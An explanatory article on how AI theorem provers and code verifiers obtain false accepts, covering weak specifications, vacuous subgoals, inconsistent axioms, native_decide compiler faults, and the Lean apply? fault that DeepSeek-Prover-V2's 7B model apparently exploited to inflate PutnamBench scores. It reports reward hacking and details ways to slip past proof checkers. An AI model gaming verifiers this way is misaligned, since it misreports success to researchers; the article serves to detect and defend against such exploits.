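A weak specification needs no special command. One of the paper's examples is a function that removes duplicates from a sorted list. Its specification requires the output to be strictly increasing, to contain only elements of the input, and to include every element of the input. Without the last requirement, this program would be correct:

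```
fn unique_sorted(s: Vec<i32>) -> Vec<i32> {
    Vec::new()
}
```

It always returns an empty list, which is strictly increasing and contains no elements from outside the input. The verifier would be correct to accept it.

The full system had three filters. Simple text rules rejected trivial preconditions and `assume(false)`, an instruction that exempts code from verification. A language model compared each translation with its Dafny source several times and rejected it if enough verdicts were unfavourable. Finally, an "exploit model" tried 32 times to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any attempt passed the verifier, the system discarded the translation.

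The loop collected 579 such exploits alongside 247 accepted translations, and used them as examples for later exploit attempts. The exploit model is effective at detecting specifications that permit a very simple wrong program. It is less likely to detect an error at one boundary value, because exploiting that error may require an almost correct program. It can also reject a sound specification if the task has a trivial solution.

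With the filtered examples, Llama solved 32.9 percent of 85 programming tasks, up from 11.8 percent with ordinary examples. People wrote the specifications for these tasks, so weak specifications from the loop could not have inflated the score.

### Subgoals inside a proof

A prover also writes statements when it divides a proof into steps, but these do not change what the whole proof establishes:

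```
theorem parent (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 2 * x) (hx : x ≠ 0) : x = 2 := by
  have h1 : (1 : ℝ) = 1 := rfl
  have h2 : x * (x - 2) = 0 := by linear_combination h
  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h2 with h3 | h3
  · exact absurd h3 hx
  · linarith
```

Each `have` introduces a subgoal and proves it. The subgoal `h1` is worthless, but it cannot make `parent` false, because the kernel checks the complete proof of the original statement. If a subgoal is false, its proof fails, and so does the parent's.

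The risk arises when trainers extract subgoals as separate problems, as Ren and colleagues did for expert iteration. From `parent`, this would produce one useful exercise about x(x − 2) and another whose goal is to prove 1 = 1. The second adds a valid but worthless proof to the training set. The effect is limited if the loop attempts only unsolved problems, since the prover will solve 1 = 1 in the first round and not attempt it again.

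Ren and colleagues extracted each subgoal in two forms, one with the earlier subgoals as premises and one without. Adding these premises can make a subgoal vacuous. Suppose a proof sketch for `parent` wrongly claims x < 0 as its first step. That step can't be proved, so the sketch fails. But the next subgoal, extracted with x < 0 as a premise, is vacuous because x < 0 contradicts the original hypotheses, which force x to be 2. Its proof may enter the training set even though the parent theorem remains unproved. Trainers can avoid this by using the earlier subgoals as premises only after the prover has proved all of them.

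DeepSeek-V3, which wrote these sketches, received no reward for easy subgoals, so training did not push it towards them as it pushes a conjecturer. Early in the later reinforcement learning stage, however, Ren and colleagues penalized proofs that left out lemmas from the prover's own written plan. A prover could avoid the penalty by planning trivial lemmas, although the team found that the penalty improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

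## Unintended axioms and trust in compiled code

A proof can be worthless because of the axioms it rests on, even when the formal statement is faithful and the kernel works correctly. The kernel does not check whether those axioms are true or whether the trainers meant to allow them.

One false axiom is enough to prove everything. Suppose an axiom lets us prove some statement P, while ordinary mathematics lets us prove "not P". Since P holds, "P or Q" holds for any statement Q. But "not P" rules out P, so Q must hold. Q can be Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation, or any exercise in the training set, even if the axiom is unrelated to Q's subject.

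A contradictory axiom can look much like a safe one. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examines what users of a C compiler verified in Coq have to take on trust. It explains that an axiom asserts that a type has an element without defining one. In one example, the type consists of the natural numbers below 0, so it has no elements and the axiom is contradictory. If the bound is 10 instead, the axiom is harmless, and a user can confirm this by naming any natural number below 10.

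A true axiom can also make a proof worthless. If a problem file declares the theorem itself as an axiom, the prover can finish in one line by citing that axiom. This creates no contradiction, but the proof contains no argument for the theorem.

### What an axiom audit lists

The following file contains an unproved lemma and a theorem that depends on it:

```
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n + n = n := by
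  sorry

theorem target : 1 + 1 = 1 := helper 1

#print axioms target
```

Lean fills the gap in `helper` with the axiom `sorryAx`, and `target` depends on this axiom because it cites `helper`. Lean's warning about `sorry` appears on `helper`, and the proof of `target` does not contain the word, so a filter that checks only `target` would miss the problem. The output of the last line, however, shows the dependence on `sorryAx`.

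An axiom audit would reject `target`, because `sorryAx` is not one of the three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`). Rute (2025) recommended on the Lean forum that researchers build all their proofs and then audit each one this way.

An audit from August 2026 found that checking which axioms a proof uses can make a difference. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compared ways of searching for proofs with three existing provers, without training them further. Its usual check required that a proof compile and that the checking server detect no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had passed.

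All the proofs that failed the audit came from one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on one benchmark, PutnamBench. With 32 attempts at each of the 659 problems, the model appeared to solve 13, but four of the proofs depended on `sorryAx`. With 128 attempts it appeared to solve 18, but eight of the proofs depended on `sorryAx`. Quadrupling the attempts seemed to add five solved problems but actually added one. Vamshi and Yang also tried a tree search that proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language and spends more attempts on the promising ones. It appeared to solve 27 and 44 problems, but the audit removed 11 and 19 of them. The proofs had passed the usual check because of a missing `sorry` warning, which the next section explains.

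The same model produced no such proofs on miniF2F, which is much easier. This fits the earlier calculation that false accepts make up a larger share of accepted proofs where sound proofs are rare. But the PutnamBench counts come from single runs, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts under tree search to the search itself. They found that none of the proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover depended on `sorryAx`.

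Lean's `#print axioms` command does not always list every axiom a proof depends on. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which proves properties of Ethereum programs, reports that the command can miss axioms reached through imported inductive types (types defined by listing the ways to build their elements). The fault affects the listing, not the kernel.

An audit also cannot detect an assumption written as a hypothesis. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents formalized a long proof from quantum complexity theory under human supervision. One lemma was supposed to construct a measurement with certain properties. An early version instead took the existence of such a measurement as a hypothesis, so anyone using the lemma had to supply the construction. Such a lemma can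 compile without `sorry` or any extra axiom.

At one point only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, yet 114 of the project's 283 target declarations were not fully formalized. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten because the missing work became visible again. The team also wrote a program to look for signs of unproved assumptions in declarations linked to the paper's results, and it flagged 63 declarations in an earlier snapshot. Lu and colleagues eventually completed the proof with only the standard axioms. A system can add hypotheses in this way only if it also writes or revises the statements it proves.

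### Axioms in libraries and problem files

The clearest case of a prover using an axiom that the prover's developers had overlooked comes from Coq. In *Graph2Tac*, Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to suggest proof steps from a graph of the current goal and the definitions it uses. They tested it on whole software packages absent from the training data. They discovered only after benchmarking that three of the test packages contained inconsistent axioms, which the packages' developers had included for use during development or for special logical manipulations.

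In the package `tlc`, the axiom stated that falsehood holds. One version of Graph2Tac used it to prove 192 of the 500 test theorems (38.4 percent) within the five-minute limit per theorem. The other two packages had less obvious versions of the same fault. `hott` defined a new type with no elements and then declared that it had one, and `haskell` contained an unfinished definition that supplied an element of any type. A search of the source code for an axiom that states `False` would have missed both. The same version of Graph2Tac used the fault in `hott` for nine theorems and the one in `haskell` for three. Even a simple method that copies tactics from similar recent proofs used the `hott` axiom twice.

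The axiom also distorted a comparison between models. The version that is not given the names of definitions used the `tlc` axiom in 192 proofs, while a version that is given them used it only five times. The first version appeared much stronger on that package mostly because of the axiom.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues mention two facts that may explain the gap, although they do not make the connection. One of the training packages also contained an axiom declaring falsehood, and the nameless version computes the same representation for any two new definitions with the same structure. If it had learned from the training package that such an axiom finishes proofs, it could have recognized the one in `tlc` at once. In the other version, the names may have made the representations of the two axioms less similar.

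Graph2Tac learned from existing proofs and received no reward for finding new ones, so it was not trained on false accepts. But expert iteration on `tlc` with the same check would have added all 192 proofs to the training set.

DeepSeek's benchmark ProverBench has axioms in its problem files. When the benchmark was released, Rute noticed that the files seemed to place auxiliary definitions above the theorem. If a translator puts an axiom there, the prover can use that fact without proving it. An audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced 199 findings of this kind in ProverBench and none in the other four benchmarks.

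The team's program flags any user-defined axiom that asserts a proposition, without testing whether the proposition is true, so the 199 flagged axioms are not necessarily false. They may also come from fewer than 199 problems, since one problem file can declare several axioms. The example the team prints asserts that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1. This is true, because −a/(1 + a) equals −1 + 1/(1 + a) and the last fraction is positive. A prover could not derive a contradiction from this axiom, but it could use the axiom to skip a step that the problem may have required it to prove.

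Neither Ammanamanchi and colleagues nor any other published source reports a prover using one of these axioms. This is weak evidence that none did, because Vamshi and Yang's axiom audit did not cover ProverBench. A strict audit would reject any proof that used the axioms, including one from a prover that treated them as a legitimate part of the problem. It is better to remove the axioms from the files and state any condition that belongs to the problem as a hypothesis of the theorem.

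### Unproved lemmas and axioms written by the model

Benchmark problems usually come with `sorry` in place of a proof. If such a statement is still in the file when the prover starts work, the prover can cite it as though it were proved, just as `target` cites `helper` above. This can happen when trainers put many problems in one file, or when they leave the original unproved theorem in the file and ask for a proof under a new name.

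Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` for problem statements. Lean then checks that the statement is well formed but does not let later proofs use it. A filter that compares the statement with a separate copy and runs an axiom audit on the result would also work.

A prover can also write an axiom itself. Many filters let it state and prove its own lemmas before the main theorem. If it declares a lemma with the keyword `axiom` instead, the file compiles without the warning Lean gives for `sorry`, so it would pass both a search for `sorry` and a check for warnings. Trainers can ban the word `axiom`, but a Lean file can also contain programs that add declarations while it compiles, so inspecting the finished theorem is safer than searching the file's text.

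None of the published audits describes a Lean prover that learned to do this in training. The closest documented case is the spread of `assume(false)` in the loop that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, but that model learned the command from examples in its prompts rather than from a reward.

### Proofs by compiled computation

Some axioms enter a proof because the user has asked Lean to trust a computation. The next theorem is an example:

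```
theorem primes_below_1000 :
    ((Finset.range 1000).filter Nat.Prime).card = 168 := by
  native_decide
```

A computer can check the statement that there are 168 primes below 1,000 by testing each number, and Lean has two tactics for such cases. With `decide`, the kernel evaluates the test step by step according to the rules of the logic, which is safe but can be extremely slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the test to machine code and runs it at full speed. If the answer is "true", Lean accepts the theorem using an additional axiom, which states that the compiled code's result is correct.

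The kernel never repeats the calculation, so the proof holds only if the compiler translated the program correctly, the resulting code ran correctly, and every function in it returned the value that its logical definition prescribes. The last condition can fail because Lean lets programmers attach a fast implementation to a function for use in compiled code without requiring a proof that the implementation agrees with the definition.

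An axiom audit shows this dependence. Older versions of Lean list one general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, while recent versions generate a separate axiom for each computation, so the list can be very long. For the main theorem of *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026), it contains the three standard axioms and 1,215 generated ones. The generated axioms cover finite checks on integers and polynomials, while the argument that connects these checks to real numbers is an ordinary Lean proof. A team that allows such axioms has to identify them reliably. If its filter checked only names, a prover could get its own axiom accepted by giving it a similar name.

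The main reason to allow `native_decide` is that some legitimate proofs are impractical without it. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a competitive card game, uses it in 145 proofs. The researchers tried `decide` instead, but the kernel either could not evaluate their matrix calculations or ran out of time. They believe that a version the kernel can evaluate is possible, but that it would require substantial work and take much longer to check. They acknowledge that a single compiler fault in the relevant arithmetic could invalidate all 145 proofs, though they know of no such fault.

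Another argument for permitting `native_decide` applies when the aim is to produce software. GasStationManager, who wants guarantees about how executable code behaves, points out that such guarantees require trust in the compiler even if `native_decide` is banned. He suggests that it may be reasonable to allow the tactic from the start of training if the trainers know the risks.

The objection to the tactic is that it replaces trust in a small kernel with trust in a whole compiler, including all the hand-written fast implementations. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known faults in the compiler and in these implementations have already produced proofs of `False`. They recommend that evaluations forbid or carefully restrict the tactic, and the Lean community's tool for checking untrusted proofs also disallows it.

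This argument is stronger in training than in ordinary use. A mathematician who uses `native_decide` to count primes has no reason to look for compiler faults and will probably never encounter one. A prover in reinforcement learning makes millions of attempts and earns reward for any that happens to trigger a fault. If it finds a proof of `False` this way, it can reuse that proof to prove every other statement.

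Large computations do not always need compiled code. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) concerns the conjecture that no three consecutive whole numbers are all "powerful", where a number is powerful if each of its prime factors divides it at least twice. The project split the search into 3,524 pieces, each small enough for the kernel to check, and its two main theorems depend only on the standard axioms. A separate Python program calculated the values that each piece had to match. The full set of checks takes too much computing time for the free service that re-tests the project after every change, so that service relies on saved records for this part.

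### How often provers use compiled computation

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu), presented at ICML 2026, audited 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. All 635 passed a lenient standard, which allowed the axioms that `native_decide` introduces but no `sorry` and no other extra axioms. Under a strict standard that also ruled out the `native_decide` axioms, all of DeepSeek's proofs passed, but only 186 of Kimina's did. The other 11 all used `native_decide`.

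GasStationManager had already noticed the 11 proofs in May 2025, when he ran a stricter checker on Kimina's published solutions. He used OpenAI's model o3 to explain one of them and found that the tactic was only counting the elements of a small set. Nobody has reported that any of the 11 exploits a compiler fault. The prover used a permitted shortcut, and the evaluators should have set a rule beforehand on whether such proofs count as solutions.

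The choice of rule affects the score only modestly. The prover solves 197 of the 244 test problems (80.7 percent) if proofs that use the tactic count, and 186 (76.2 percent) if they don't. A ban would probably lower the score by less than this, because a prover trained without the tactic would find another proof for some of these problems.

The clean result for DeepSeek needs some caution. In May 2025, participants in a forum thread on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found an unfinished proof among the miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had released, so the ProofGate audit either used different files or missed it. Yang and colleagues found that the "released proofs" of Goedel-Prover-V2 for miniF2F were only the benchmark's statements, each followed by `sorry`, so nobody could check that system's score from the release.

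### A disagreement about strings

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a fault that shows what users must trust when they use `native_decide`. Its article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a very short Lean file that appears to prove the theorem, and the editor displayed its usual blue check marks beside it.

The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` could prove that it contained text. Any theorem can be proved from these two contradictory results.

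The compiled implementation of the string function returned a wrong answer, which `native_decide` turned into an axiom. The kernel then correctly derived the theorem from this false axiom. `#print axioms` showed the problem by listing an axiom generated by `native_decide` alongside the three standard ones.

Trail of Bits came across this fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review; no prover found it in training. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. The correction first appeared in a test release of version 4.34.0.

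Before the correction, a training filter that applied ProofGate's lenient standard would have accepted this proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a similar proof of its negation. The strict standard would have rejected both, even if no one knew about the fault. A team that permits `native_decide` can limit the damage by recording which proofs use it. When someone reports a compiler fault, the team can re-run those proofs on a corrected version of Lean and drop the ones that fail from the training set.

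## The apply? fault and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The best-documented false accepts by a trained prover come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. The known examples all contain `apply?`, a Lean command that searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal and leaves a gap in the proof if it finds none. Lean normally warns about the gap, but in the version DeepSeek used, a second mistake in the same proof could hide both the warning and the error message for that mistake. DeepSeek's acceptance filter then counted the attempt as a proof.

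### How DeepSeek trained the prover

The prover comes in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each has two modes. In direct mode it writes Lean code straight away. In reasoning mode it first works through the problem in ordinary language, which makes its output about ten times as long.

Ren and colleagues trained the direct mode by expert iteration on problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. The problems came from autoformalization, public datasets and the 244 validation problems of miniF2F, which the team broke into subgoals. They kept miniF2F's 244 test problems for evaluation.

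To prepare the reasoning mode, the team looked for problems that a 7B prover could not solve in one piece, even though it could prove every subgoal. For each problem, they joined the subgoal proofs into a complete proof and paired it with the written reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that had planned the subgoals. They fine-tuned the 671B model on the resulting hundreds of examples and on the direct-mode proofs, then applied reinforcement learning to the reasoning mode. Each reinforcement learning step used 8,192 attempts, 32 at each of 256 problems.

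The team trained the 7B model separately, starting from an older base model. They fine-tuned it on attempts from the 671B model's reinforcement learning and on direct-mode proofs from expert iteration, then ran reinforcement learning on it as well.

The team evaluated DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in Lean 4.9.0, then about ten months old, and presumably trained it with the same version. They reused the checking environment from the previous prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Huajian Xin, who worked on both provers but left before V2 was finished, wrote in the forum thread on the release that the older checker relied on Lean's messages and that the new one should work the same way. Such a checker accepts a proof if Lean reports no error and no `sorry`, but it does not test whether the theorem exists afterwards.

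### How Lean users found the faulty proofs

On 1 May 2025, Wang Jingting pointed out in the thread that both proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance without it. Ren and colleagues had included the proofs, which were solutions to PutnamBench problems, to illustrate a technique that the 7B model had apparently discovered. Rute noticed that one proof left most of the theorem's assumptions unused. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through the server that the Kimina-Prover team used for checking, which classed it as valid only if `sorry` was allowed. Pietro Monticone then found that both proofs were incomplete in Lean 4.9.0.

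The problems were A4 from the 2005 Putnam competition and B4 from 2007. Thomas Zhu put the 2005 proof into a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project, where it compiled without errors or warnings. He could not reproduce the 2007 result, because the printed proof had an indentation error that the team may have introduced when copying it into the paper.

DeepSeek had also released solutions to 439 miniF2F problems. A text search found `apply?` in one of them, a validation problem about non-negative numbers. If n such numbers have product 1, the prover must show that their sum is at least n. The released proof tried to use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which it stated roughly like this:

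```
have am_gm : ∀ (x : ℕ → NNReal) (m : ℕ),
    (∑ i ∈ Finset.range m, x i) / m ≥
      (∏ i ∈ Finset.range m, x i) ^ (1 / m) := by
  intro x m
  apply?
```

The right-hand side should be the m-th root of the product. But m is a natural number, so 1 / m rounds down to 0 when m is 2 or more. This is the same mistake as in the miniF2F problem about the fourth root of 11. The right-hand side is then 1, so the step requires the average of any two or more non-negative numbers to be at least 1. Two zeros are a counterexample, so the step is false and the search could not have succeeded.

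### How the fault works

The explanation comes mainly from Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, a second forum thread that he opened the next day. It depends on how Lean handles universes, the numbered levels into which it sorts types to avoid paradoxes such as a set of all sets. Cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, exist at every level. The function `Cardinal.toNat` turns a cardinal into a natural number. If someone applies it to a natural number n, Lean first has to convert n into a cardinal, but the expression doesn't specify the cardinal's level.

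This example, adapted from one in the first thread, claims that any natural number is at most any other:

```
theorem below (n k : ℕ) : k ≤ n := by
  calc
    k ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
    _ = n := by simp
```

In Lean 4.9.0, the following happens:

1. `apply?` finds no proof of its goal. It prints some partial suggestions and fills the gap with `sorryAx`, marked as "synthetic". Lean's front end uses synthetic placeholders to keep going after an error, and any code that inserts one is supposed to report an error first. `apply?` did not.
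2. Because Lean cannot work out the level of the cardinal, it adds a level parameter to the proof. The theorem's statement has no such parameter.
3. The front end detects the mismatch and raises an error. The error message quotes the faulty expression, which contains the synthetic placeholder. Lean hides such messages, because normally the user has already seen the error that led to the placeholder.
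4. The hidden error still stops work on the theorem. Lean never reaches the step that sends the proof to the kernel, adds the theorem to the environment (its record of everything accepted so far) and warns about `sorry`.

The file compiles, but the compiled result does not contain the theorem. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, showed this with a similar two-line "proof" of `False`. Lean 4.9.0 gave no error for the proof, but reported an unknown identifier when the next declaration used the theorem.

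The fault requires both mistakes. If a proof contains a failed `apply?` but no unresolved level, Lean adds the theorem and gives the usual warning. If it contains an unresolved level but no synthetic placeholder, Lean prints the error. Zhu confirmed the placeholder's role by writing one into a proof by hand, without `apply?`. The error message disappeared, and it came back when he changed the placeholder from synthetic to ordinary.

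`Cardinal.toNat` is one way to leave a level unresolved. `Type*`, which stands for a type universe at an unspecified level, also did this in the faulty miniF2F proof.

The fault also got past several checks that careful users rely on. The editor showed no errors or warnings, and a project build that treats warnings as failures succeeded. The program lean4checker, which sends a file's theorems through the kernel again, also reported no problem, probably because the missing theorem was not there to re-check. Looking up the theorem by name exposes the fault, because `#print axioms below` gives an error that the constant is unknown.

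Lean's developers had already removed this form of the fault by accident. A change in version 4.13.0 moved the level check later and let Lean continue after the error, so Lean adds the theorem and shows the warning. Zhu found a variant that still worked in current versions, in which `apply?` is inside the type of a definition marked `partial`. The developers fixed that within three days of his first post, in time for a test release of version 4.20.0.

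### Explanations that proved wrong

Participants took about a day to reach this explanation, after proposing several wrong ones. Auguste Poiroux ran all the miniF2F solutions and at first reported no problems, which suggested that DeepSeek had only made a mistake in its appendix. Monticone then pointed out the unfinished validation proof.

The next suspected cause was the REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns Lean's messages. Developers had recently fixed a similar fault in it. But Poiroux found that the REPL returned every message it received, and Zhu then reproduced the problem without it, which showed that the warning was missing from Lean's own output.

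Another theory was that `apply?` printed so many suggestions that the warning got lost among them. On the miniF2F problem it produced about 800 lines in a newer version of Lean, and the editor VS Code stops marking messages after 500. Poiroux wondered whether the model had learned to flood the output to hide errors. Zhu's minimal example ruled out the amount of output as the cause, because it prints only 23 suggestions and the warning is still missing.

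A separate fault in `#print axioms` caused the most confusion. When participants pasted the miniF2F proof into an online editor with a recent version of Lean, the command reported that the theorem depended on no axioms, although its proof had a gap. Rute concluded that an AI system had probably found and exploited a subtle bug in the command. Zhu replied that he had added the `#print axioms` line himself while investigating, and that as far as he knew DeepSeek did not use the command. In further tests, Lean 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx`, while a test release of 4.19.0 listed nothing. The model was trained with Lean 4.9.0, so its training could not have rewarded it for exploiting a fault that appeared ten versions later.

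That newer fault also needs an unresolved universe level, which is why one proof triggered both. Newer versions of Lean process parts of a file in parallel. After the level error, they left the theorem's name in the general environment but not in the kernel's. `#print axioms` searched the kernel's environment, found nothing and reported an empty list.

| | `apply?` fault | `#print axioms` fault |
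|---|---|---|
| Versions of Lean | up to 4.12.0 | from 4.19.0 |
| Gap in the proof | failed `apply?` | any `sorry` |
| Error message | none | yes |
| Output of `#print axioms` | unknown constant | no axioms |
| How it came to light | published proofs from DeepSeek | Zhu's debugging |

A filter that rejects files with errors and also runs an axiom audit would catch both. Either test alone would miss one of them.

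Zhu also changed his mind about `Cardinal.toNat`. He had first called it a coincidence that the faulty proofs contained expressions with unresolved levels. Once he saw that such an expression was necessary for the error to disappear, he withdrew much of what he had written and concluded that the model had discovered and exploited the fault.

### The dispute over the word "soundness"

Rute at first called the problem a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that the term means precisely that the kernel accepts a proof of something false. Rute withdrew it the same evening and apologized for being too sensational. In Zhu's thread, Morrison also said the problem was not a soundness bug, because no later proof could use the supposed theorem, but called it a bad fault in the user interface.

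The objection is correct, because the kernel never received the proof and so could not have wrongly accepted it. But Rute's concern did not depend on what the fault was called. He argued that hardly any Lean users check their proofs with external software, and that a student could have used the same trick to cheat on an assignment. In training, the model receives the same reward whether the kernel made a mistake or the filter took the absence of an error message from the front end to mean that the proof was valid.

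Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. Massot mainly blamed DeepSeek's filter for not checking that the kernel had accepted each proof. Morrison likewise thought that any AI training pipeline should check that the theorem is in the environment. Morrison pointed out that a user could redefine Lean's `theorem` command to do nothing, and any file would then compile. Zhu agreed that the kernel could not tell the two cases apart, but stressed that this proof used only standard tactics, looked innocent and passed the usual automatic tests. Both points seem fair, because DeepSeek's filter lacked a simple and necessary test, and few Lean experts had suspected that ordinary tactics could make it necessary.

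### What DeepSeek changed in the paper

In the first version of the paper, Ren and colleagues presented the behaviour as an achievement. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they reported that the 7B model in direct mode solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model did not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62 of 658. They attributed these extra solutions to the 7B model's frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma on problems about the sizes of finite sets.

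DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results contained a warning sign. The table gives the scores for the largest number of attempts on each benchmark, which was 8,192 for miniF2F and 1,024 for the other two.

| Model and mode | miniF2F test | ProofNet test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 75.0% | 24.7% | 23 solved |
| 7B, reasoning | 82.0% | 29.6% | 11 solved |
| 671B, direct | 78.3% | 31.2% | 16 solved |
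| 671B, reasoning | 88.9% | 37.1% | 49 solved |

Reasoning helped both models on every benchmark except PutnamBench, where the 7B model solved twice as many problems without it. In this direct mode, the 7B model also beat the far larger model running in the same mode. If all 13 extra solutions were false, the direct mode would have solved 10 problems, one fewer than the reasoning mode, which would fit the pattern on the other benchmarks. Such an unexpected result is a good reason to read the proofs, though it does not prove that all 13 were false.

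Doubts about the headline figure spread quickly. The software news site InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, who was concerned about misformalized problems and the PutnamBench proofs. Among other requests, Rute asked DeepSeek to recheck every benchmark. He expected the miniF2F score to change by only one solution but was more worried about PutnamBench because DeepSeek had not released those proofs.

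The larger model's result mostly held up. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, announced on 3 June 2025 that all 49 proofs had passed GasStationManager's checker, SafeVerify. But when he compared the formal statements with the original problems, he found errors that made two of the statements much easier than intended. After he corrected them, DeepSeek's count fell to 47 of 657. `apply?` had nothing to do with this drop. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which describes a later competitor, also gives DeepSeek's count as 47.

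By early August, DeepSeek had revised the paper. According to GasStationManager's summary on the forum, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, so the combined total of 62 was too high. It also states that the behaviour is "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's outputs, a phrase the first version had used about the supposed skill. The revised paper adds an example in which the prover exploited contradictory hypotheses in a CombiBench problem about the minimal period of an infinite word.

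The faulty miniF2F proof also disappeared from DeepSeek's released solutions. In the paper's validation-set results, the relevant group fell from 18 of 18 problems solved to 17. The test-set score of 88.9 percent did not depend on this proof. Several participants had rechecked the released solutions in Lean 4.9.0, and every other proof passed, although one needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory.

They could not simply have used a current version of Lean for this, because 73 of the solutions failed in version 4.19.0, mostly for harmless reasons such as renamed items in the library. This probably helps explain why teams keep old versions of Lean in their training systems long after the developers have fixed the faults in them.

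### The 2026 audit of the 7B model

The released 7B model stayed the same after the paper was revised, and other researchers went on using it. In Vamshi and Yang's August 2026 audit, described in the previous section, between 31 and 44 percent of the model's apparent PutnamBench solutions were false, depending on the search method and the number of attempts.

These proofs had also passed because a `sorry` warning was missing, but the fault may not have been exactly the same. In the 2025 cases, the theorem does not exist, so `#print axioms` reports an unknown constant. Vamshi and Yang instead reported proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, which normally means that Lean did add the theorem. Their program may have counted a missing theorem as a dependence on `sorryAx`, or the warning may have disappeared in a related way.

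In ProofGate, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found no unfinished proofs among DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions. They audited 438 solutions, the number left after removing the faulty one from DeepSeek's original release of 439. They almost certainly used the corrected release, which would explain most of the difference. They also examined selected solutions to fairly easy problems, whereas Vamshi and Yang generated new attempts and found false accepts only on the much harder PutnamBench.

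Kimina-Prover, one of the two provers that passed the audit, may have done so because of how its proofs were checked during training. The Kimina team's server flagged DeepSeek's faulty proof as incomplete, so if the team trained its prover with the same server, such proofs would have earned no reward. But the audited models also differ in their training data and methods, and three provers are too few to isolate the effect of this check.

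### Whether training strengthened the habit

Training probably had something to do with it. Xin reported that he had not seen `apply?` in any proof generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which the team had checked in the same environment, so the habit was new in the second version. Ren and colleagues described the use of `Cardinal.toNat` as frequent, and Vamshi and Yang obtained false accepts with as few as 32 attempts per problem, so the published examples were not rare accidents picked from thousands of attempts.

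However, the model had not learned to use the trick whenever it was stuck. Rute was surprised that it did not use `apply?` more, because it could have "solved" everything that way. Leni Aniva suggested that the model had not yet been trained long enough for the trick to become dominant.

Vamshi and Yang's counts allow a rough estimate of how often the model produces false accepts. After the audit, plain sampling with 32 attempts per problem left about 650 problems without a sound proof, and the model had produced false accepts on four of them, or about one per 5,000 attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, it produced eight, or about one per 10,000. If the trick had been equally likely on every problem, four times as many attempts should have produced about 16. The shortfall suggests that the model uses the trick mainly on certain kinds of problem, though the counts are small enough for chance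 to play a part. Even such a low rate matters in expert iteration on unsolved problems, where sound proofs are rare.

The one faulty miniF2F proof is the most direct evidence that false accepts entered the training data. In the first version of the paper, Ren and colleagues counted 220 validation problems as solved during expert iteration and its subgoal exercises. The 671B model later solved two more with 8,192 attempts each, both from the AIME, a high-school competition. The faulty proof was for a problem in a different group, where all 18 problems had counted as solved during training. DeepSeek lowered that count to 17 when it removed the proof, so the team apparently had no sound proof to replace it. If the filter accepted the faulty proof during expert iteration, the team's procedure would have added it to the fine-tuning data and stopped further attempts at the problem.

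It is less clear which model wrote that proof. GasStationManager took the corrected count as evidence that it was the 671B model, because the paper presents the table as that model's results. But according to the same table, the validation results come from the training process, which combined DeepSeek-V3's plans with a 7B prover. The proof could therefore have come from either the 671B model or that process. If the 671B model wrote it, DeepSeek's statement about that model's outputs is too broad, although it may still be true of `Cardinal.toNat`, since this proof used `Type*`.

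### Which stage was responsible

The first version of the paper attributed the 7B model's new "skill" to reinforcement learning. That stage could well have strengthened a rare trick, because it gives a lot of weight to a single success among 32 attempts.

However, the habit appeared in direct mode, whereas Ren and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to improve reasoning mode. If reinforcement learning were the main cause, reasoning mode should have had the inflated PutnamBench score, but it solved 11 problems, fewer than half as many as direct mode. Direct mode learned mostly from expert iteration, so that stage is the more likely cause.

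Expert iteration does not fully explain the trick either. The team fine-tuned the 671B model on direct-mode proofs from expert iteration too, yet reported that it did not use `Cardinal.toNat` in this way. The smaller 7B model may have copied a few bad examples more readily. Its own reinforcement learning may also have affected direct mode, since both modes share parameters. It seems most likely that expert iteration introduced the trick and later training of the 7B model made it more common, but this is a guess.

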